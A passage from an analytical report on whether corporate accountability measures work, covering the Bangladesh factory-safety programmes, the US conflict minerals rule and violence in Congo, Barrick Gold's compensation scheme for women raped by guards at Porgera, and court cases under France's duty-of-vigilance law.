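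The gains came from factories that were already well managed. Badly managed factories did not improve significantly, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs, perhaps because the new committees raised hopes that were not met. For some measures, the sample was too small to establish a difference between the two groups. The Alliance helped fund the trial. Every factory in the trial already belonged to the Alliance, so the trial measures the effect of closer enforcement, not of the whole programme.

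### What explains the improvement

Unions and campaigners usually credit the binding contract. In a statement in Textile Focus, the groups that signed the Accord as witnesses listed legal enforceability first among the model's vital elements. Comparing the Accord with the Alliance is a rough test of that view, and the Stern Center's figures for early 2017 give it little support.

| | Accord | Alliance |
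|---|---|---|
| Factories making or finished with repairs | 1,580 | 676 |
| Share of hazards reported as fixed | 75% | 75% |
| Share of factories behind schedule | 94% | 35% |
| Factories that had finished everything | 7 | 72 |
| Factories excluded or suspended | 60 | 145 |

A year later, about half of the Alliance's factories had completed their repairs, its director told Epatko. The comparison is loose because the programmes collected their data differently. Many factories also belonged to both, so the Accord's engineers may deserve some credit for the Alliance's results, and the Alliance might never have existed without the Accord to compete with. Still, the less binding programme did not do visibly worse at getting repairs made. A contract may instead help a programme last longer. The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, and 22 of its 29 members joined a successor, while the Accord's brands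 are still under legal obligations in 2026.

Exclusion looks more important for the factories themselves. The Alliance suspended more than twice as many factories as the Accord, from a much smaller pool. This must have frightened the others, and it also removed some of the slowest factories from the Alliance's statistics. Managers told the LSE researchers that they had "no choice" but to comply, because membership had become almost a licence to export. A single brand buying two percent of a factory's shirts could not have created that pressure. Boudreau cites a study by Amengual and Distelhorst of the clothing company Gap, in which a failed audit improved a supplier's compliance only when it came with a threat to cut orders.

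Brands have that leverage only over the factories they order from directly. The 2,256 factories in the two programmes were less than a third of the more than 7,100 that made clothes for export, and many of the rest did overflow work for larger factories. At least 16 people later died behind locked exits in a fire at a garment factory and chemical warehouse in Mirpur, Dhaka. According to the International Accord, neither site appears to have been in its programme. Excluding a factory also leaves its workers in an unsafe building that no brand has any further reason to repair.

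Inspection also worked better for hazards that were easy to recheck. Engineers can recheck a fire door, as they rechecked chimneys in Gujarat, so an owner has less to gain from the deceptions that defeat social audits. An inspector of AI models would need tests that are comparably hard to dispute. Inspection has a poor record where no such test exists. Workers in the LSE survey still complained of forced overtime, abusive managers and low pay. The New Indian Express reported in *Bangladesh to increase garment sector pay after protests* (2026) that in November 2026, after protests, the national wage board agreed to raise the minimum wage.

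Other conditions were specific to Bangladesh. More than a thousand people died in one morning in a building where workers made clothes for well-known brands, and within weeks companies that had resisted joint action for years agreed to it. Clothing made up about four-fifths of the country's exports, so factory owners who lost their Western buyers had few other customers, and the brands could not easily find as much cheap capacity elsewhere. The state was too weak to inspect the factories, which left room for a private inspectorate, at least until the owners pushed back.

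Pakistan is the first test of whether the model can work without some of these conditions. Engineers had inspected 351 factories there by March 2026, and more than 100 brands have signed up again for the period from January 2026. Hugo Boss and the Polish company LPP are among four that declined, according to IndustriALL's *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord* (2026). The contract still binds only the brands that choose to sign it.

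## Did the US conflict minerals rule reduce violence?

Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of July 2010, targeted the money that armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo took from mines. It required companies to find out and publish where the tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold in their products came from, but did not ban any purchases. Congress hoped the publicity would steer business away from mines that funded fighting, leaving the armed groups with less to fight with. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, wrote the detailed rule in August 2012, and companies filed their first reports in 2014.

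### What a company has to file

The rule covers companies that report to the SEC, broadly those with publicly traded shares, if they make, or hire others to make, products that need any of the four metals. It covers a listed phone maker, for example, because phones need tantalum for capacitors and tin for solder.

The phone maker first asks whether the metals came from Congo or one of nine neighbouring countries. The rule requires this inquiry to be reasonably designed and carried out in good faith, but doesn't prescribe a method. If the metals may have come from the region and may not be scrap, the company must investigate their source and chain of custody using a recognised framework, and file a longer report. Nearly all companies use the OECD's framework, according to *Conflict Minerals* (2024), a study by the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress.

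Several tiers of suppliers may separate a phone maker from the smelter that buys the ore. Most companies therefore survey their suppliers to get the names of the smelters, then compare those names with a list of smelters that have passed an industry audit. Between the mine and the smelter, tracing schemes keep ore from approved mines in tagged bags. Any of these steps can fail. In 2023, 43% of companies complained of incomplete or inaccurate survey answers. Smelters also treat their sources as a commercial secret, so some audit programmes publish only a combined list of source countries for all their smelters.

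Under the US rule, a company that cannot trace its metals reports that it cannot. Even a company that discovers it has been funding an armed group only has to report this and faces no sanction, as Kavanagh points out in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says*. The upstream duties in the EU directive go further by requiring companies to act on the harm they find.

The rule originally required companies to list any products "not found to be 'DRC conflict free'", a form of public shaming, but in April 2014 an appeals court held that this requirement violated their freedom of speech. SEC staff then told companies that they could leave out such labels, and that they needed an independent audit only if they chose to call a product conflict free. Only seven of the 1,017 companies that filed in 2023 submitted an audit. In 2017 the staff added that they would not recommend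 enforcement against companies that left out the due diligence part. This guidance does not bind the commission, but Mondaq's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1 2026* reports no notable regulatory change since then, and the basic duty to inquire and file remains.

### What companies learned

GAO read a random sample of 100 of the 2023 filings. Its estimates have a margin of error of up to ten percentage points. The 2015 figures come partly from an earlier study, GAO (2016).

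| | 2015 filings | 2023 filings |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that reached a preliminary view of where their metals came from | 49% | 63% |
| Of those that did due diligence, could not determine the source | 67% | 62% |
| Of those that did due diligence, could say whether armed groups benefited | about 3% | 15% |

Companies have become better at the first inquiry but have made no clear progress on the harder question of where the metal came from. In the 2022 filings, 53% could not tell, according to Kavanagh, but the samples are so small that the differences between years may be chance.

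In 2023, every company that reached a conclusion about whether its metals had benefited armed groups reported that they had not. Conditions at the mines make this surprising. Researchers from the International Peace Information Service, a Belgian institute, visited 829 small mines in eastern Congo between 2021 and 2023 and found armed groups, army units or criminal networks interfering at 35% of the tin, tungsten and tantalum mines and 55% of the gold mines. Perhaps only the most careful companies could trace their metals, and they bought from mines with less interference. But the rule also makes it safest for a company to report that it could not determine the source, because most of its competitors report the same and admitting to funding a militia invites a scandal.

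### Violence after the law

To find out whether the law had made Congo safer, GAO used records of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians from July 2004 to December 2022. It divided eastern Congo into 90 territories and compared those the law was likely to affect most with the others, before and after July 2010. GAO put a territory in the first group if Congo's president had banned mining there in late 2010 or if it contained mines on a US government map of conflict zones. The comparison adjusted for metal prices, rainfall, earlier violence nearby, lasting differences between territories, and events that affected the whole region, such as elections.

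GAO found no evidence that violence had fallen, and found that it had spread around small gold mines. In an affected territory with an average number of gold mines, the chance of at least one violent event in a given month was about 69% higher than the model would otherwise predict, and the chance of a battle was about double. These estimates measure how widely violence occurred. GAO's results for the number of violent events were less consistent, and the link with gold mines disappeared in one version of the analysis.

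Tin, tungsten and tantalum mines showed no such spread. One version of the analysis found that violence had become less likely in the affected territories with the fewest or the most of these mines. A separate comparison of eight neighbouring countries with similar poor countries elsewhere found no effect.

The difference probably arises because gold is much easier to sell without papers. It is valuable, portable and easy to melt, whereas the other ores leave the mine mixed with rock that can help identify their origin. Much of Congo's gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia, which the American rule does not cover. Armed groups that were losing income from tin or tantalum therefore had good reason to fight over gold.

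### The SEC's objections

The SEC disputed the study while it was still in draft. Its most important objection was that GAO attributed everything that followed the Dodd-Frank Act to the disclosure rule. Congo banned mining from September 2010 to March 2011, and in 2011 two coalitions of electronics companies announced that they had stopped buying from smelters that could not show their ore was unconnected to the conflict. Both happened before the SEC had written a rule. GAO answered that companies and governments were acting in anticipation of the rule, so it had caused these effects too.

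That is a reasonable way to judge a law, but it makes the result less informative about disclosure. GAO used the Congolese ban to decide which territories counted as most affected, so its comparison cannot separate the ban's effects from those of the American law. A study by Baik and colleagues (2024), which GAO cites, comes closer to isolating the effect of the reports because it examines what changed after companies began filing them in 2014. It found that conflict became less likely in territories with an average number of tin, tungsten and tantalum mines, and more likely in those with an average number of gold mines. The SEC also cited the study's finding that conflict fell across Congo and its neighbours together, but GAO rejected that result because it did not separate Congo from the other countries and used no data from before 2010.

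The SEC also argued that the records of violence were unreliable and that other events could explain the rise. If reporters paid more attention to mines after 2010, recorded violence there would rise even without a real increase. GAO replied that the records for 2010 and 2011 contained fewer conflicts than villagers remembered, and that its result held when it excluded a large new source of reports. The link with gold also remained when the analysis stopped in 2016, before a general surge in violence.

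None of these checks fully accounts for the rebellion of M23, an armed group that reportedly has Rwandan support. In 2012, after the law passed, M23 captured the capital of North Kivu, a province that GAO counted as affected. The rebellion could explain extra violence in North Kivu, but it is less clear why it would have made violence spread most in areas with many gold mines. After the SEC's comments, GAO claimed only an association between the rule and the spread of violence, although it still calls the rule a likely contributor in one heading.

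### Lost work and infant deaths

Three earlier peer-reviewed studies, all of which GAO cites, reached similar or gloomier conclusions:

- Parker and Vadheim (2017) looked at the period before 2013 and found that armed groups became more likely to loot and attack civilians. Groups that had lost their income from mines may have turned to robbery.
- Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt (2018) found that where a territory had a typical number of gold mines, the law led to more fighting, more looting and more attacks on civilians.
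- Bloem (2023) found that the probability of conflict roughly doubled through 2016.

These findings are weaker confirmation than they appear, because GAO modelled its analysis on this research and all the analyses use the same database of violent events. An error in the data or in the choice of comparison territories could affect every result.

Bloem also found evidence of a more direct harm. The number of workers at the tin, tungsten and tantalum mines in the study's data fell by 42% to 51%. Small-scale miners have few other ways to earn money in eastern Congo, so Bloem suggests some joined armed groups instead.

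Lost income can also cause deaths without any fighting. In *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights* (2016), Parker, Foltz and Elsea estimated that the law raised the probability of infant death by at least 143% in villages near the mines it targeted. They found some evidence that mothers had cut back on health care for their babies.

Under the Guiding Principles, a company should consider how leaving would affect people before it ends a relationship. Section 1502 covered only where metals came from, so it gave the electronics companies little reason to do this. For a company with a thousand suppliers, avoiding Central Africa was cheaper than finding out which mines there were safe. The companies changed their conduct, so their compliance was more than symbolic. But the miners lost their buyers, and the law did not require anyone to find them new ones.

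### Did tracing make the mines safer?

The best argument for the rule is the tracing schemes that grew up around it. In a 2017 cable that GAO cites, the US State Department credited the resulting reforms with reducing the presence of armed groups around tin, tungsten and tantalum mines. Through the schemes, smelters on other continents can also learn of incidents they might otherwise never hear about. One tracing organisation recorded 1,613 alleged incidents in one year across Congo, Rwanda and Burundi, and classed 159 of them as highly serious. In one, an armed group fired shots around a mine, burned down a mining police officer's house and kidnapped the officer's family.

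A 2020 study compared mining communities with and without such schemes. Households in areas with a scheme reported less interference by undisciplined soldiers and saw more of the state's mining officials, but they did not report feeling more secure. Soldiers at the mine are only one of the dangers in eastern Congo, and tagging bags of ore does not address others, such as roadblocks on the way home.

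Armed groups also have other sources of money. In 2022 M23 was earning an average of $27,000 a month by taxing people who carried goods through one border crossing into Uganda. Experts told GAO that they would not expect the rule to reduce violence much on its own, because ethnic tensions, weak government and foreign interference also drive the conflict. The rule might still have made life safer around particular mines, but the evidence for that is mixed even for the metals that are easiest to trace.

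In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness reported that the most widely used tracing scheme had tagged ore from unapproved mines, including some that armed groups occupied, as coming from approved ones. United Nations experts reported that by December 2023 due diligence had collapsed in one territory of North Kivu, and armed groups there were charging miners for access. Smugglers took some of the ore to Rwanda. Tracing has barely begun for gold. One 2021 estimate put the cost of legal export at between 12% and 19% of the gold's value, and in 2019 UN experts reported that most gold from small mines left the country illegally, usually for Dubai.

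### The campaign for repeal

GAO's 2024 study was the last that the Dodd-Frank Act required. Republicans in Congress have since used its findings to argue for abolishing the rule. In January 2026 a House committee approved a repeal bill 30 to 24, and in March the bill went on the House calendar, according to *119-hr7085* (2026) on the bill tracker wtfvote.us. In June the chairman and vice chairman of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) wrote to President Trump asking him to end, revise or waive the requirements. They put the cost of compliance at $709 million and six million staff hours, figures from a 2015 newspaper report, and argued that the rule drove American companies out of the region and left its minerals to China.

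The evidence supports their complaint that the law hurt miners, but gives less support for repealing it. Much of the harm came when buyers left in the first years after 2010, before tracing schemes covered many mines. Those schemes now give some miners a legal way to sell to companies that want proof of origin. GAO still considered supply chain transparency and reliable due diligence important as part of a wider effort to address the conflict. If companies no longer had to file, they would have less reason to ask smelters for that proof, and some smelters have already left the audit programmes.

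## Do company grievance mechanisms give victims a remedy?

The conflict minerals rule gave Congolese miners no way to complain to the electronics companies that stopped buying their ore. Under the Guiding Principles, companies should provide a grievance mechanism for such complaints. These mechanisms are mainly meant to catch small problems, such as dust from a mine road, before they grow into disputes. But at the Porgera gold mine in Papua New Guinea, the Canadian company Barrick Gold set one up for women whom its guards had raped.

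### Eight tests

The Guiding Principles list eight qualities of a good company mechanism:

- **Legitimate:** the people it is for trust it, and someone answers for its fairness.
- **Accessible:** they know it exists, and they get help with obstacles such as illiteracy, distance or fear.
- **Predictable:** they know the steps, the likely timetable and the possible outcomes in advance.
- **Equitable:** they can get the information and advice they need to deal with the company on fair terms.
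- **Transparent:** they hear how their case is going, and the public learns enough about the results to judge the mechanism.
- **Rights-compatible:** the outcomes meet international human rights standards.
- **A source of continuous learning:** the company uses complaints to improve the mechanism and prevent more harm.
- **Based on engagement and dialogue:** the company consults the intended users about the design, and tries to settle complaints by talking.

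The official commentary adds that a company cannot legitimately act alone in deciding a complaint against it. Of the eight tests, only rights-compatibility directly concerns what the victim receives, so a scheme could do well on the other seven and still pay too little.

### The scheme at Porgera

Women near the mine search its waste rock for gold, some of them to buy food because the mine took the land where their families had gardens. Guards who caught them raped many of them, sometimes in groups. Barrick owned most of the mine and ran it from 2006 to 2015. *Righting Wrongs*, a study by the human rights clinics of Columbia and Harvard law schools (Knuckey and Giannini 2015), calls the company's response over several of those years grossly inadequate. Local groups and foreign researchers kept raising the allegations until Barrick began investigating in 2010. Human Rights Watch published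 its own findings the next year. Barrick eventually dismissed 14 employees and gave the police 30 witness statements. The police made four arrests, but by late 2015 there were apparently no convictions.

The compensation scheme opened in October 2012. Barrick designed and funded it but did not judge the claims. An association led by two prominent advocates for women in Papua New Guinea oversaw the scheme, and a consultancy, Cardno, ran it day to day. Staff considered whether each woman's account was consistent and whether anything supported it, without asking for the proof a court would need. A former chief magistrate then decided whether she was eligible.

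By June 2015 the scheme had received 253 claims and found 137 eligible. Thirty-one women appealed against a rejection, and 19 won. Of the 137 eligible women, 119 accepted a package and 11 withdrew to negotiate separately. The remaining claims lapsed, some because the woman had died.

Others never applied. A local women's association had warned that publicity would put claimants in danger from their families, so the organisers relied on word of mouth. According to EarthRights International, an American legal group that represented some of the claimants, a later review found 13 women in one community who believed they had valid claims but had heard about the scheme too late.

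### What the women received, and what they signed away

At first, many women understood that they could choose from goods such as chickens and second-hand clothes to start a small business. They were insulted, because people in Porgera customarily pay substantial compensation for a serious wrong. The final agreements still called the main payment, 15,000 kina, a "business grant", but the women received it as cash in a bank account. Most packages also included counselling, medical costs, business training and school fees. Barrick valued the average package at 23,630 kina, then about $9,250, and the lowest at 23,040. Knuckey and Giannini saw signed agreements for as little as 20,180 kina and could not find out why the figures differed.

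In return, each woman gave up the right to bring any civil claim against Barrick in any country over the sexual violence. She could not negotiate this waiver. After criticism, Barrick amended it to clarify that it did not affect criminal cases. The agreement expressed regret for the harm but admitted no liability.

The UN human rights office had advised in 2013 that companies should avoid such waivers as far as possible, though it did not rule them out. Barrick's *Response to Human Rights Clinics Report* (2015) defends the waiver as an ordinary part of any settlement. Women could consult the scheme's legal adviser or choose their own at the scheme's expense, and many turned down a chance to withdraw a few weeks after signing. But the scheme's adviser worked from the same office as the staff who handled the claims, and the same association paid for both. Many women also thought they had no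 alternative. One told the researchers, "Barrick is a big company, how can I put them to court?"

The 11 women who withdrew had an alternative. EarthRights International represented them, along with people who had claims over killings at the mine, and threatened to sue in the United States. Barrick settled with all of them in April 2015. The terms are confidential, but people in Porgera widely reported that each of the 11 women received about 200,000 kina, more than eight times the scheme's average package. Women who had gone through the scheme protested and asked for another 180,000 kina each. In June Barrick offered them 30,000 each, which brought each woman's total to a little over 50,000.

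### Was it enough?

Barrick hired a consultancy, Enodo Rights, to review the scheme. Enodo Rights' *Executive Summary* (2016) praises the design and calls the remedies "equitable, even generous, under international law", but says errors in carrying out the scheme exposed women to a process they did not understand. Knuckey and Giannini had found fault with the design itself and doubted that the payments were proportionate to the harm.

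The disagreement about money depends largely on how to convert one award from Mexico to Papua New Guinea. Enodo's benchmark was a 2010 case in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights awarded $60,000 for non-financial harm to a woman whom Mexican soldiers had raped. Average income was about six times higher in Mexico than in Papua New Guinea, so Enodo treated about $9,800 as the equivalent award. EarthRights International objected that this made it cheaper to rape poor women. It adjusted for prices instead of income, and because goods cost more in Papua New Guinea than in Mexico, its equivalent was about $80,000.

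EarthRights International has the better argument, since the Mexican award was for suffering rather than lost wages, and suffering does not depend on average income. But it bases its claim that the Porgera women received only a tenth of the international standard on a figure of about $8,000, which seems to leave out the top-up. Including the top-up, the packages were worth roughly $15,000 to $20,000, depending on the year's exchange rate. That exceeds Enodo's benchmark but is at most a quarter of the price-adjusted one.

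Barrick started from what courts in Papua New Guinea had awarded for rape, which was at most 20,000 to 25,000 kina. The final packages were worth about twice that, and they also went to women who might have lost in court because they had no evidence or had waited too long. Barrick paid generously compared with what the women could probably have won in those courts.

None of the reviewers was entirely detached. Barrick chose and paid Enodo, so Enodo had the same reason to please its client that social auditors have. Enodo's most damaging findings about Barrick are therefore especially credible. Barrick pointed out that one of the Columbia and Harvard authors had co-founded EarthRights International.

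### Money the women could not keep

Enodo surveyed 62 women who had taken part in the scheme. Men in their families had threatened and beaten most of them to get the money, and many were left with nothing, according to a passage from the full assessment quoted by the anthropologist Aletta Biersack in *Olgeta Meri Igat Raits*. Some husbands left when they learned of the rape. Yousuf Aftab, who wrote the assessment, concludes in *Pillar III on the Ground* (2016) that successful claimants were often worse off, financially and socially, than before they approached the scheme.

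Enodo warned that the women's memories of the legal advice might be unreliable because local groups were campaigning for more compensation at the time. This concern applies less to their accounts of the violence, since Knuckey and Giannini had heard similar accounts from women six months earlier.

Aftab blames the decision to pay in cash. Experts on sexual violence in Papua New Guinea and local women's groups had advised against it, but claimants, male-run local organisations and foreign campaigners pressed for cash, and the scheme agreed. EarthRights International replied that the women were entitled to decide for themselves. It suggested other protections, such as larger payments to allow for theft, help moving away from violent relatives, and regular visits after payment.

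Barrick had not consulted the survivors when it designed the scheme because, it said, experts had warned that approaching them would breach their privacy. Consulting them earlier might have led to a safer way to deliver the money, but the scheme would probably still have paid cash, because many of the women wanted it.

*In Search of Justice* (Jungk, Chichester and Fletcher 2018), a study for the consultancy BSR, reports that many of the 11 women who settled separately, with better lawyers, also lost their money to theft, abuse or pressure from male relatives. Barrick and its local subsidiary paid for the study, which acknowledges that it was not fully independent.

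By then the company had a backlog of more than 940 claims about killings, evictions, pollution and other matters. These included renewed claims from the 119 women, some of whom had gone into debt to pursue them. People who used the mine's ordinary grievance mechanism described it as a "black box" that gave them no news of their cases. Jungk and colleagues wanted an independent committee to review the mechanism's decisions and an office to give victims free advice.

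They recommended talks with independent mediators, preferably leading to services rather than cash, instead of equal payments for the 119 women. They argued that human rights law allows different routes to a remedy to produce different amounts, and that a confidential settlement might reflect the cost of litigation and bad publicity rather than what the women needed. They also thought that a woman who had not understood the waiver should be able to challenge it. The company did not have to follow these recommendations and had already ruled out paying more.

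The scheme gave 119 women money that most could not have obtained in a local court, and some of them valued being heard. But it failed if judged by whether the women kept what they received. Barrick also improved its training and monitoring of guards, and women told Knuckey and Giannini that they were safer from the guards, although some reports of rape continued.

### North Mara: a claim without a court

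Barrick faces similar accusations at the North Mara gold mine in Tanzania, of which it owns 84%. Residents say police guarding the mine have killed and injured people, many of them from the Indigenous Kuria community. Some residents sued in Ontario, starting in November 2022, according to The Citizen's *Barrick, Amnesty react as court case is dismissed* (2026).

In November 2024 the Ontario Superior Court dismissed two cases, brought by 29 people in all, without deciding whether the allegations were true. According to MiningWatch Canada's *Ontario Court of Appeal Rules on Human Rights Case of Tanzanian Plaintiffs*, the judge found that the court had no jurisdiction, and would have halted the cases even if it did. On 7 April 2026 the Ontario Court of Appeal agreed that the claims belonged in Tanzania. The lower court had noted that nobody had identified a relevant witness in Ontario, according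 to Law Times' *Victims of alleged police violence, killings at Barrick mine must litigate case*.

The claimants can in principle bring a new case in Tanzania. But the campaign group Rights Action says in *Immunity from liability for Canadian corporate giant Barrick Mining* (2026) that nobody has yet sued Barrick or the mine in Tanzanian courts over the police's conduct, despite decades of violence around the mine.

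The accused at North Mara are also state police, whereas those at Porgera worked for the mine. Barrick says the police acted independently, as Mining Weekly's *Ontario Court of Appeal dismisses appeal over alleged human rights abuses* reports. If so, and if Barrick did not otherwise contribute to the violence, then under the Guiding Principles it should use its leverage over the police but need not compensate the victims.

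### National Contact Points

People who cannot get into court can complain to a government office. Every state that adheres to the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies must have a National Contact Point, which promotes the guidelines and handles complaints that companies have ignored them. A union, community or campaign group sends in a complaint, and the office decides whether it deserves a closer look. If so, the office offers to mediate, and it publishes any agreement the two sides reach. If the company refuses to take part or the talks fail, the office publishes a statement, which may include recommendations. Some offices also say whether they think the company broke the guidelines.

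The record looks different depending on which complaints one counts. The OECD's own review of 2011 to 2015 found that about half of the complaints the offices accepted for examination ended in an agreement. An agreement may only commit a company to a new policy, however, so this figure is a poor measure of remedy. *Remedy Remains Rare* (2015), by the network of campaign groups OECD Watch, looked at 250 complaints filed since 2000, including those the offices had turned away. It found that about 14% brought the victims some benefit and only 1% directly improved their conditions.

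Compensation is possible but unusual. In 2017, after a complaint to the Dutch office, Heineken agreed to compensate workers who had lost their jobs at its subsidiary in the Democratic Republic of the Congo during the civil war.

The offices cannot compel a company to act, because the guidelines are recommendations and mediation is voluntary. Jungk and colleagues note that a complaint about Porgera had already gone through this route, which they found slow, potentially expensive and unsuitable for individual cases of harm. The Canadian office's only sanction is to recommend that the government withdraw support, such as help from its trade officials. That could matter to a mining company seeking export finance, but it would matter much less to a company that doesn't need government support.

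A complaint to the United Nations, like the one since made against OpenAI, has a similar weakness. The 119 women asked a UN working group in November 2016 to help them obtain equal compensation, and the group was still considering their case almost two years later.

### Does the threat of a lawsuit make companies pay?

The top-up at Porgera is the best evidence that legal claims made outside a grievance mechanism can raise what the mechanism pays. Barrick's scheme had finished paying its supposedly final packages when 11 women settled with the company outside it. About two months later, Barrick more than doubled what the women in the scheme had received. It said in a statement that year that the extra money was meant to bring them broadly into line with the 11. By December it was arguing that the two groups were not comparable, because a lawsuit involves evidence, investigation and legal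 defences. That is a fair reason for paying different amounts, but it does not explain why the settlement with the 11 women led Barrick to pay the others more.

The waiver supports the same conclusion. A company benefits from a promise not to sue only if the person making it could otherwise cause trouble in court. Women who could realistically sue only in Papua New Guinea received packages based on what its courts awarded, while women with American lawyers reportedly received far more for similar harm.

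The comparison has weaknesses. Nobody outside the negotiations knows the exact amounts, and one woman in the scheme had heard figures of both 75,000 and 200,000 kina. The settlement also covered claims over killings, and such settlements often include legal costs. The other women had organised and protested before the top-up, so the threat of a lawsuit was not the only pressure on Barrick.

Barrick opened the scheme two and a half years before the settlement, after campaigners had exposed the rapes and the company's own investigators had confirmed that guards were committing them. Litigation therefore doesn't explain why the scheme existed. Publicity seems to have persuaded Barrick to pay something, while the threatened lawsuit raised the amount. After the Karachi factory fire, KiK similarly agreed to pay while victims were suing it. They later lost the case, so the families gained more from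 the possibility that KiK would lose than from the judgment.

This kind of pressure depends on there being a court that might take the case. The North Mara ruling makes the threat of a lawsuit in Ontario less credible for people harmed by a Canadian company's mine abroad, which weakens their position in private negotiations. People harmed by an AI system whose developer is in another country could have the same difficulty. Even a successful threat helps mainly those who made it. The 11 women's settlement is confidential, so the next woman to bring a claim against the mine will negotiate without knowing what Barrick paid them.

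## What have the French, German and Norwegian laws changed?

The Karachi fire victims who sued KiK and the North Mara residents who sued Barrick both lost in court. Neither group could rely on a statute that held companies responsible for failing to do due diligence. France passed such a law in 2017. Norway's took effect in July 2022 and Germany's in January 2023, though neither goes as far as the French law in letting victims sue.

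Until then, due diligence had been mostly voluntary. In a survey of businesses for the European Commission's 2020 study of due diligence in supply chains, just over a third said they carried out due diligence on all their human rights and environmental impacts. Most companies that did any due diligence looked no further than their direct suppliers. Companies that take the subject seriously are more likely to answer such a survey, so ordinary practice was probably weaker.

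| | France | Germany | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies with 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, counting subsidiaries | Since 2024, companies with 1,000 employees in Germany | Larger companies, including many with only about 50 employees |
| Main duty | Publish a vigilance plan and carry it out | Analyse risks, take complaints and act on violations | Do due diligence, publish an account of it and answer questions from the public |
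| Who enforces it | Civil courts | A federal agency | The consumer protection authority |
| New right to damages | Yes | No | No |

### France: a plan that a court can examine

A French vigilance plan covers the company, the businesses it controls, and the subcontractors and suppliers with which it has an established relationship. It must contain five things, which the Cour d'appel de Paris' *Arrêt du 17 juin 2025* (2025), a ruling by the city's appeal court, quotes from the commercial code:

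- a map that identifies, analyses and ranks the risks;
- procedures for regularly assessing subsidiaries, subcontractors and suppliers;
- suitable action to reduce risks or prevent serious harm;
- a channel for warnings, drawn up in consultation with trade unions;
- a system for tracking the measures and judging whether they work.

Anyone with a sufficient legal interest, such as a union or a campaign group, can send the company a formal notice. If the company has not complied after three months, they can ask a court to order it to comply, and the court can add a financial penalty for delay. A separate article makes the company pay for harm that meeting these duties would have prevented.

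For several years the courts rarely examined the plans themselves. A judge rejected a case over the electricity company EDF's conduct in Mexico because the campaigners' notice concerned the 2019 plan and EDF had since published another. A case against the water company Suez over Chile failed on similar grounds. In a case about TotalEnergies' oil project in Uganda, the judge found that the campaigners' demands had changed too much between the notice and the hearing. Under the reasoning in the EDF case, a company could force campaigners to start again by publishing its next annual plan.

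### La Poste: orders to improve the document

The first ruling on the content of a plan concerned the French postal group La Poste, which has about 230,000 staff. In May 2021 the union Sud PTT sent it a notice about issues including undeclared work at subcontractors, harassment and the company's response to Covid-19. In December 2023 the Paris court of first instance ordered La Poste to add a proper risk map, set up procedures for assessing subcontractors based on those risks, consult the unions about its warning channel, and publish a real system for tracking its measures.

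The appeal court confirmed all four orders in June 2025. Its summary, *Premier arrêt au fond de la chambre 5-12 de la cour d'appel* (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2025), explains that the map was too general to identify the most serious and most likely risks. The company also had to exchange information and proposals with the unions before designing the channel, instead of showing them a finished draft.

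The union had asked for much more. It wanted La Poste to publish a list of its subcontractors, adopt specific safeguards against undeclared work and harassment, and immediately end contracts with subcontractors that used undeclared labour. The first court refused all of this and declined to attach a financial penalty to its orders. The union did not appeal against the refusals, so the higher court never considered whether La Poste's actions were adequate.

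The court mainly ordered La Poste to produce a better document. Consulting the unions and assessing subcontractors go beyond paperwork and may lead to better working conditions, but no judge required La Poste to change how it treated anyone. La Poste (2025) responded, four years after the union's letter, that it had already carried out the parts of the first judgment it had not contested.

### Yves Rocher: the first damages

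The cosmetics group Yves Rocher owned a factory near Istanbul, where 157 of the 379 workers joined the union Petrol-İş within a few months in 2018. The Turkish subsidiary challenged the union's status and in May dismissed 132 employees, many of whom had taken part in the organising campaign. The French parent company ordered an audit, changed the local management, and in March 2019 signed a settlement that covered 126 of the dismissed workers. Eighty-one former employees, the union and two French campaign groups eventually joined a lawsuit in Paris.

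On 12 March 2026 the Paris court found the parent company liable. The group's plans for 2017 and 2018 had analysed the risks from suppliers and purchases but not those from its own subsidiaries, according to the court's summary, *Jugement du 12 mars 2026 dans l'affaire dite « Yves Rocher »* (Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, 2026). The legal specialists Bright, da Graça Pires and Jouen note in their commentary, *The Yves Rocher Judgment*, that this was the first time a French parent company had to compensate victims under the law.

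To win damages, the workers had to show that the gap in the plan had caused their dismissal. The company replied that local managers had dismissed them, and that a better plan would at most have made prevention more likely. The court looked instead at what the parent company knew and could have done. An audit before it bought the factory had warned that Turkish companies tended to obstruct unions. The parent had also pointed to its quick response in 2018, and so admitted that it had the power to step in. The court concluded that the parent could have prevented the harm by taking the known risk into account.

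Yves Rocher also argued that the claims came too late under Turkish law, much as KiK had done with Pakistani law. The court applied French law instead, because the legislature had clearly meant the statute to cover harm abroad. If Germany had had a similar law in 2012 that covered companies of KiK's size, the Karachi families might have obtained a judgment on KiK's conduct.

The awards were small. Bright and colleagues report that six workers received €8,000 each, although the court's summary gives €8,000 as the total for the former employees. The union received €40,000 and the campaign groups a symbolic euro. Seventy-two workers got nothing from the court because they had accepted the 2019 settlement for the same harm. Like the waivers at Porgera, that settlement protected the company from a later and possibly better claim.

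Yves Rocher had sold its Turkish subsidiaries in 2024, so the claimants dropped their request for a better plan, and the group was not ordered to change its behavior. But compensation is one of the four signs of constraint, and here it clearly resulted from the due diligence law. It came almost eight years after the first dismissals.

### TotalEnergies: what customers do with the product

In 2020 four campaign groups took TotalEnergies to court over climate change, and the City of Paris supported the case. The groups wanted the company to identify the climate risks from its business and cut emissions in line with the Paris Agreement. Its plan covered emissions from its own operations and the electricity it bought, but not the "scope 3" emissions from customers burning its oil and gas.

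On 25 June 2026 the Paris court held that TotalEnergies' plan was incomplete without the emissions from burning the fuel it sells. In its summary of the ruling, the court reasons that extracting, refining and selling a barrel of oil inevitably leads to someone burning it (Tribunal judiciaire de Paris, *Jugement du 25 juin 2026*, 2026). It gave the company six months to add these emissions to its risk map, together with measures to address them. However, it held that a judge can't take the company's place and impose precise measures or a target.

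For now, this too is an order for a better document. The court kept the case open to check the new measures and will hold its next hearing on 21 January 2027. TotalEnergies has appealed, arguing that the law does not cover how consumers use its products, as La Tribune's *Devoir de vigilance* (2026) reports. The appeal does not suspend the order, so the revised plan is still due around the end of December 2026.

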